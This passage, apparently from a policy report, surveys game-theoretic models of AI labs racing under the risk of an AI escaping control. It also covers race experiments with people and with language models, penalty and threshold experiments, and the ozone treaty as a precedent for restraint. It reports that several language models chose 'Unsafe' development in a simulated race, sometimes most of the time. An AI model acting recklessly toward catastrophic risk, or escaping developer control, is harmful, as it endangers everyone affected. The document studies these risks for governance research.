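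If the risk is below about 12 per cent, the labs would not race as fast as Gan assumes, however strong the contest. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent, but these are for the overall risk, and the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher. The benefit of delay also depends on progress in safety research. Without it, a month's delay would only add a month of exposure, and the labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

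### One lab's restraint, open publication and audits

If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The cautious lab's own work is safer, but a catastrophe at either rival would still destroy its stake.

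A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold in this model either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan's labs choose one level of research for the whole period, so they cannot retaliate against a lab that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate, so a pledge can hold. Gan's result is therefore a strong argument against pledges that nobody checks, but a weaker one against pledges where the other labs would notice a breach and retaliate.

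Open publication would remove both forces if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. The labs would share a single frontier, so none could get ahead and speed would not help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance that frontier, bringing everyone's arrival forward and increasing everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh danger against delay as the whole industry would, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

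Real publication falls short of this ideal. A delay before publication gives the publishing lab a head start, and research kept private brings back the contest. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. The model also covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, so it omits Szilard's concern that published findings may help people who want to do harm.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord would not slow the labs, since each would gain as much as before from arriving first. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would feel safer going faster and would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The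 risk would still fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, but a common rule with the same share for safety would reduce it to 4.1 per cent.

The mathematical model does not measure how well auditors do their work. An auditor who could delay a dangerous AI model until it passed would in effect set a speed limit. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, audits might also help firms pace themselves if the audits revealed hidden progress to rivals, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

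### The number of rivals

More competitors usually make these races more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. When the same pool is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of "doom" rises.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to lose, on average, if anyone achieves artificial general intelligence. Suppose, for example, that ten firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and there is an even chance that the race instead ends in a catastrophe that costs every firm 50. Each firm can expect 5 from the prize and a loss of 25 from the catastrophe, or −20 in total. If one firm's withdrawal would not change the risk, a firm expects −25 from leaving, so it stays in,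 although all ten would be better off if nobody raced.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this could explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the model, a firm's credible commitment to go slowly can also make its competitors slow down. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

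Limiting resources such as computing power is less reliable. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of those resources on safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But a policy that leaves a few companies in charge of a powerful technology also concentrates power, a harm that the model's risk of doom does not include.

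*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe would hit a player just as hard whoever caused it, its size cancels out when the player compares racing with waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard favours restraint, because a leader that pauses reduces the danger and a rival may respond by pacing. The conclusions differ depending on whether one party's restraint makes the disaster less likely. If someone else would cause it anyway, a greater danger gives no party a reason to stop.

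### Rewards and penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with penalties in a race where teams choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe teams move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Teams tend to imitate whoever does best, so successful behaviour spreads.

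Suppose unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster for an unsafe winner | What is best for the teams together | What spreads without incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

In the middle range of risk, an unsafe team can take the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe development spreads even though it makes the teams worse off. At a 50 per cent risk, for example, two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only half the time, so they get about 75 per cent of what two safe teams would. Copying a rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games, doesn't help here.

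In a model by Han and colleagues, safe teams can penalize unsafe ones, slowing them down by, for instance, reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them. Safe teams can also reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds up the recipient. Either action slows the team that takes it. In the middle range, penalties usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards do, and they can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. Rewards work only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver.

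However, strong penalties can also suppress unsafe development when the risk is low and the teams would be better off taking it, a drawback that rewards do not have. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high. This advice assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, which is wrong for the worst technologies. If the disaster also hurt others, unsafe development would be worthwhile at fewer levels of risk, so there would be less reason to worry about penalizing it too heavily.

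*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells other firms access to an AI system, where those firms bear some of the costs if the system is unsafe. In the model, audits and fines raise the company's investment in safety without public money, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. Competition among the customers generally increases investment in safety, so competition can have opposite effects on safety depending on whether it is between buyers or developers.

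### How the assumptions differ

| Model | Rivals | Who bears the disaster | What rivals can observe or respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | All teams | Capabilities, in some versions, but they choose only once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Both firms | Each other's progress, at once or after a lag |
| Gan | Usually three labs | All labs | Nothing during the race, because each sets its research level once |
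| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Any number of firms | Everyone, including firms that stay out | Credible commitments to go slowly |
| Han and colleagues | Pairs from a larger population | The team that took the risk | The other team's last choice |

All five models give a large advantage to whoever is ahead. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that research has concentrated on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might coexist and companies might share safety tests or profits. In Gan's model, if each month of head start counted for half as much, racing labs would take about 29 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Reducing the winner's advantage could therefore slow a race without limiting research.

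The models also assume that the players calculate correctly. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test how people behave in such games.

Most of these models are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think theirs might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster that ends a firm's profits is roughly like one that destroys a state. But a government may also fear that its rival will use a lead to dominate it, and a model of profits can't represent that fear well.

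*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower starting six months behind the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of its early progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower keeps racing, some rules within the leading country reduce the risk from its own labs but increase the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable.

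A joint pause avoids this, but each country must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development could reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the time the follower would need falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating, until its cost exceeds what one of them gains from the agreement, which happens after 18.9 months.

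Verified safety research by both sides would extend the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these limits. Like the risks in Gan's other model, the figures depend on assumed payoffs. An agreement that also limited the growth of computing power should last longer, since that growth shortens the time to respond. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which could be a government's main reason for refusing inspections.

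## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Researchers place people, and lately AI models, under rules like those in the mathematical models and record what they do. The stakes are small, but researchers can change one rule while keeping the others fixed, which is impossible with historical cases.

### A race between two people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built such a game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two strangers online each run a company, and in every round both choose between Safe and Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A Safe move advances a company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. An Unsafe move also earns more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival plays Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays Unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the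 fifth on has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race has nine rounds. The player whose company has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished.

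| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Average points each if both always play Safe | Average points each if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum of 10 per cent, a pair did slightly better by racing. At 90 per cent racing was ruinous, yet people chose Unsafe nearly as often. Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare 60 with 90 per cent, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent treatment later. It did differ significantly from the others, but 69 per cent of its players were South African, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment, so the groups were not closely matched. (Nationality did not significantly predict anyone's choices.)

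The scoring may explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who does the same earns 59 points. A rival who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and, even in the 90 per cent treatment, runs only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. That rival averages about 99 points. The higher maximum risk lowered the average score from always choosing Unsafe, but choosing it occasionally could still earn more than always choosing Safe.

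The rival's last move predicted people's choices better. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. But Domingos and Han thought of this analysis only after seeing the data. In the regression they had planned, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was much weaker and just missed statistical significance.

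The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

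Every pair in the study was racing, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It also leaves out shared danger, because a setback ruins only the player who took the risk.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into the same race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ran from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models also differed in how they responded to risk:

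| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is close to the best that two identical players can do.

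Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar games and found eleven patterns of play, though 13 per cent of the games fitted none. All eleven appeared in the people's games, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. But the comparison is between 340 different people and repeated runs of a single model, and one person playing 60 times might show just as little variety.

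When a sentence in the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, had almost no connection with how they played. A developer's instructions to an AI agent could therefore matter more than the incentives the agent faces, at least with models like these.

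Pham and colleagues used only two small models in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 per cent of the time. The experiment is a poor test of the prediction that more rivals make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

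A model can also return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The seven models are mostly newer and may well do better, but without the same test it is hard to say how much of their play was strategic.

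### Fines and rewards

Neither race let players reward or penalize each other. Most of the experimental evidence on such rewards and penalties comes from public goods games. Suppose four players each have 10 coins and can put any number of them into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and shares it equally, so every coin contributed returns half a coin to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20 coins. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 25 and the others with 15.

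In experiments published between 1999 and 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to fine one another. The fines deterred free riding, and contributions rose. Players paid even when they would never meet the offender again and so could not profit from any improvement in the offender's behavior.

But fines destroy money. If the three contributors each spend 2 coins to take 6 from the free rider, the free rider ends up with 7 coins instead of 25, which makes free riding a bad choice. The four players' total also falls from 70 to 46.

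*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested when the benefit outweighs this cost, using online games with 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, with and without fines. Fines raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does. A second wave of games found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, at the edge of statistical significance.

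The effect of fines varied widely around the averages. In the second wave, fines cut earnings by 44 per cent under one set of rules and raised them by 29 per cent under another. Whether players could talk to each other was more than three times as useful for predicting the result as any other rule. Longer games made fines work better only if players could talk. Fines worked better when players could also reward each other.

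The price and severity of the fines hardly helped to predict anything. This is odd, because the size of the penalty decides the outcome in the two-player game with penalties of 1.5 and 2.5. The statistical model may have missed a real effect, or groups that can agree on what they expect of one another may not need heavy fines. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results. Even the academics' average forecast was barely better than giving the same answer every time, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about how a new penalty will work.

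In a 2011 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange found that rewards and punishments increased cooperation by statistically similar amounts. If so, rewards have an advantage in groups like these, because a reward gives money to another player while a fine destroys it.

### When players punish the wrong people

Fehr and Gächter's results depend on players aiming their fines at free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods games with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some groups, people fined generous contributors as heavily as free riders. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens often fined contributors, while students in Boston, Melbourne,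 Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. In some places, fining contributors cancelled out the benefit of fines seen elsewhere.

Herrmann and colleagues found that this kind of punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. The economist Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China had little such punishment. With only 16 groups, it is hard to separate one national trait from another.

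Rivals who can penalize each other may likewise use that power to settle scores or to hold back a competitor that is keeping its word. Taking decisions about penalties away from them could help. In a later experiment by Fehr and others, punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions.

### Choosing to live under penalties

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would join a group that could penalize them. They let 84 people move between groups whose members could reward and punish each other and groups whose members could not. Most people avoided the groups with sanctions at first. By the end, everyone had moved to the groups with sanctions, according to the abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes.

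Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories. The original result replicated clearly in five of them and more weakly in the other two.

So people will sometimes freely choose penalties once they have seen how groups do without them. But the experiment leaves out free riding by outsiders, the main obstacle to a treaty. Each group had its own fund, so people outside the sanctioning group got nothing from its members' contributions.

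### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a shared disaster might make penalties unnecessary. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 cheap chips at €0.10 each and 10 expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost each player €15. Players announced nonbinding pledges before contributing.

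The expected threshold was always 150 chips. The five treatments differed only in how precisely the players knew it.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

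In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the catastrophe. In the third, every group was certain to suffer it, although the range was only ten chips wider.

Self-interest predicts this sudden collapse. Suppose the group plans to contribute enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses the €0.05 it would have paid them, for a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, holding back that chip adds 1/*w* to the chance of catastrophe, at an average cost to the player of €15/*w*. Cheating therefore pays when

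0.95 > 15/*w*, or *w* > 15.8

With a range of 10, holding back a chip costs an average of €1.50, and nobody gains by it. Widening the range to 20 lowers the average cost to €0.75, and everybody gains by holding one back. A small increase in uncertainty turns a trust dilemma, where each player will contribute if the others do, into a prisoner's dilemma.

Only some kinds of uncertainty have this effect. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players still cooperated when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation broke down when they did not know where the threshold was.

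This is worrying for technologies whose danger point is unknown. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape control, or how cheap DNA synthesis must become before somebody uses it to start a pandemic. The danger point could lie anywhere in a wide range, so each developer can reasonably think that its next step probably won't cause a disaster.

By the same arithmetic, a fine for each missing chip could restore cooperation. Just over €0.20 per chip would be enough with a range of 20 chips, but a range of 100 would require more than €0.80. Research that narrows the uncertainty therefore reduces the penalty an agreement needs. Contributing would also be worthwhile, even with a range of 100, if the catastrophe cost each player more than €95 and the others did their part. A danger of extinction might be big enough to outweigh even great uncertainty, but only for people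 who believe in it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties, and give the ozone treaty's trade restrictions as an example.

Warnings might arrive in time to narrow the range of possible thresholds. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. Members of a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold.

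| What players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vague one made no reliable difference. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten gave the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. These players could trust the warning completely, whereas real warnings about a new technology would probably be disputed, especially by those with the most to lose from stopping.

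### From students to firms and states

An experiment with a £2 prize cannot show what a company will do when it expects to win or lose billions. Larger stakes make cheating more tempting but also give people a reason to think harder about the consequences, so it is unclear which way the results would shift.

The failures probably carry over to companies and governments better than the successes. When the threshold was uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg's students still contributed more than the zero that pure self-interest predicts, partly because some chips were cheap. A company that answers to investors, or a government that fears an enemy, may be less generous. If groups of students who mostly meant well failed when the threshold lay somewhere within a range of 20 chips, there is little reason to expect rival states to do better without outside penalties.

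However, firms and states can negotiate for years, send inspectors and offer side payments, which the students could not do. Talking strongly affected whether fines worked, so a laboratory game without it may make cooperation look harder than it is. But unlike a fined student, a state can also leave the game or threaten the people who impose the fine.

None of the experiments tested coercion in the strict sense, because a fined player could always pay and keep free riding. The power to punish also never let anyone make their own removal impossible. Laboratory games can therefore help compare incentives, but they offer almost no evidence about how an authority strong enough to stop a race would behave once it had won.

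## The ozone treaty: payments and trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest historical case of states restraining a valuable technology through incentives. Governments agreed to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that industry used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics. They used payments and trade restrictions, neither of which was available to the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game.

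CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys many ozone molecules, thinning the layer that shields life from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

### The terms

The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. In 1987 the richer members agreed to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level and halve them by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got an extra ten years at each stage, and had to stop by 2010.

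In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching for developing countries. A refrigerator factory, for example, can apply for the cost of converting its production line. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the grants. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts the total so far at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries.

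The treaty barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside it from 1990, and from selling CFCs to them from 1993. Members later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans that contained CFCs from them as well. A country that had not joined was exempt if it could prove it was meeting the treaty's limits, so the restrictions penalized using CFCs rather than refusing to sign.

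### Why governments joined

Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a developing country 10, and its own cuts would bring it health benefits worth only 2. It would lose 8 by joining on the same terms as a rich country. Delaying the cuts by ten years shrinks both the cost and the benefit by about 39 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. If the trade ban would cost the country 8 when all its trading partners have joined the treaty, the ban would cost it 4 when half of them have.

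| Terms on offer (invented figures) | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|
| Same schedule as rich countries | −8 |
| Ten-year delay | −4.9 |
| Delay, plus a trade ban with half its partners inside | −0.9 |
| Delay, trade ban, and the Fund pays the cost | +5.2 |

The trade ban becomes a stronger incentive as membership grows. In this example, the ban would be enough without the Fund once about 61 per cent of the country's trading partners had joined. The treaty's designers ensured a large initial membership by requiring at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, before it could take effect. Members also had a reason to impose the ban, since it protected their own manufacturers from competitors who still used CFCs.

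The order in which countries joined fits this account. China and India stayed out in 1987, when the treaty had a delay and a trade ban but no fund. In 1990 the donors promised $160 million over three years, and up to $80 million more if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The donors were protecting their own cuts, which growing refrigerator sales in China and India could have cancelled out. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, also joined in 1992, and the usual explanation is the trade ban. But after 1990 every hesitant government faced both the fund and the ban, so it's hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

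Similar incentives encourage members to comply. Members report their production and trade each year, and a committee looks into shortfalls. The committee usually offers help first, but the members can suspend a country's access to the Fund or its trading rights. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the members combined foreign aid for closing its factories with limits on its exports. A later amendment requires any country still producing a substance after its deadline to stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it.

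### What the treaty achieved

The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The official scientific assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (November 2026) reported an estimate that the Antarctic hole would recover in the 2070s. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) blamed unusual weather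 for its size, and said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the treaty would cost the world $235 billion by 2060. It valued the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, a figure that excludes the roughly 333,500 skin cancer deaths it expected the treaty to prevent. CFCs also trap heat, and the treaty's original measures may avert up to 1°C of global warming by 2050, according to an analysis that IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports.

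In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring Americans $3,575 billion in benefits and cost them $21 billion. It estimated that the same cuts would bring the United States $1,373 billion in benefits, about 65 times their cost, even if no other country took part. On these figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because making the cuts was its best choice whatever other countries did. The side payments and trade rules mattered for countries with less to gain or more pressing uses for their money.

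### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had opposed regulation since the 1970s, and around 1980 it stopped looking for substitutes because the threat of new rules had faded. In 1986 it began supporting international limits. In early March 1988 it still refused to stop making CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over populated regions, DuPont announced that it would stop.

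DuPont supported a treaty partly because the science had improved. It also expected strict American rules, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. It could hope to sell substitutes at higher prices once governments had removed cheap CFCs from the market. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, so losing them would not threaten the company.

The explanation that the treaty succeeded because DuPont already had substitutes, so governments gave up very little, is true of spray cans but much less true of refrigeration and electronics. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and manufacturers had switched to cheap hydrocarbons. For the other uses, chemists knew of promising compounds, but nobody was making the main replacement for car air conditioners on a commercial scale. DuPont said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation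 created a market for them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued that the treaty created that market by guaranteeing that CFC sales would fall.

The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this by comparing patents and scientific articles about CFC substitutes with those about other industrial chemicals. Work on the substitutes rose sharply after 1987 relative to work on the others. This is good evidence that the treaty sped up invention, but it doesn't show that the same would happen with a technology that has no promising alternative. Some CFC substitutes already existed, which made a modest first agreement affordable, and that agreement made it profitable to develop the rest.

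### The CFC-11 case

Production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, should have almost ended by 2010. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11, but those leaks couldn't easily account for the increase, so somebody was probably making it again.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas using measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese one. Concentrations jumped when the wind came from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the gas had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China, mainly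 Shandong and Hebei provinces, had grown by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which was 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because monitoring stations are too far apart to cover much of the world.

China inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and tightened its rules. By 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back, without any trade penalty against China. China had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, and its agreements allowed the Fund to cut payments if it exceeded its limits. It is unclear whether China acted because of the money, the embarrassment or a wish to enforce its own law. The damage may not be over, since a lot of the gas could still be trapped in new foam. Montzka said a large hidden stock would delay the ozone layer's recovery by a few more years, according to the South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists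 said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*.

The episode shows that outside measurement can catch cheating that official reports miss, but exposing it took about six years. Measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from chemical plants, still do not match what countries report. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties encouraged countries to share HFC-23 data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

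An exemption in the treaty may also delay the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because its negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. They estimate that these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties discussed the exemption in November 2025 but postponed a decision, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported.

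### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, in the Rwandan capital, the parties agreed to cut HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
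| Developed | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| A second developing group, with a later schedule | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 that had not done so included Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Kazakhstan. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it starts only in 2033, so they have little to fear from it yet.

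For 2027 to 2029 the parties gave the Fund $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, down from about $526 million in the previous three years. Expert advisers had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations, so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. If the Fund runs short, some governments may find that the later cuts in controlled chemicals cost them more than they gain.

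### What Kyoto lacked

The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, and Canada missed its target under it. The protocol came ten years after the ozone treaty and differed from it in several ways.

| | Ozone treaty | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Binding limits after a delay | No binding limits |
| Payments to them | The extra cost of meeting those limits | Credits for individual projects |
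| Countries that stay out | Lose trade in the controlled substances | No penalty |
| Members that miss a target | May lose funding or trading rights | Owe a larger cut in the next period, which they can avoid by leaving |
| Estimated US benefits and costs | $3,575 billion and $21 billion | $12 billion and $325 billion |

The estimates in the last row come from *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who collected them and thought they largely explained why the United States embraced one treaty and rejected the other. The country could expect about $170 in benefits for each dollar it spent on the ozone treaty, and 4 cents for each dollar it spent on Kyoto. A trade penalty might still have brought it into Kyoto, as Nordhaus's climate club suggests, but the penalty would have had to outweigh a large net cost, much more than the ozone treaty's penalties had to overcome.

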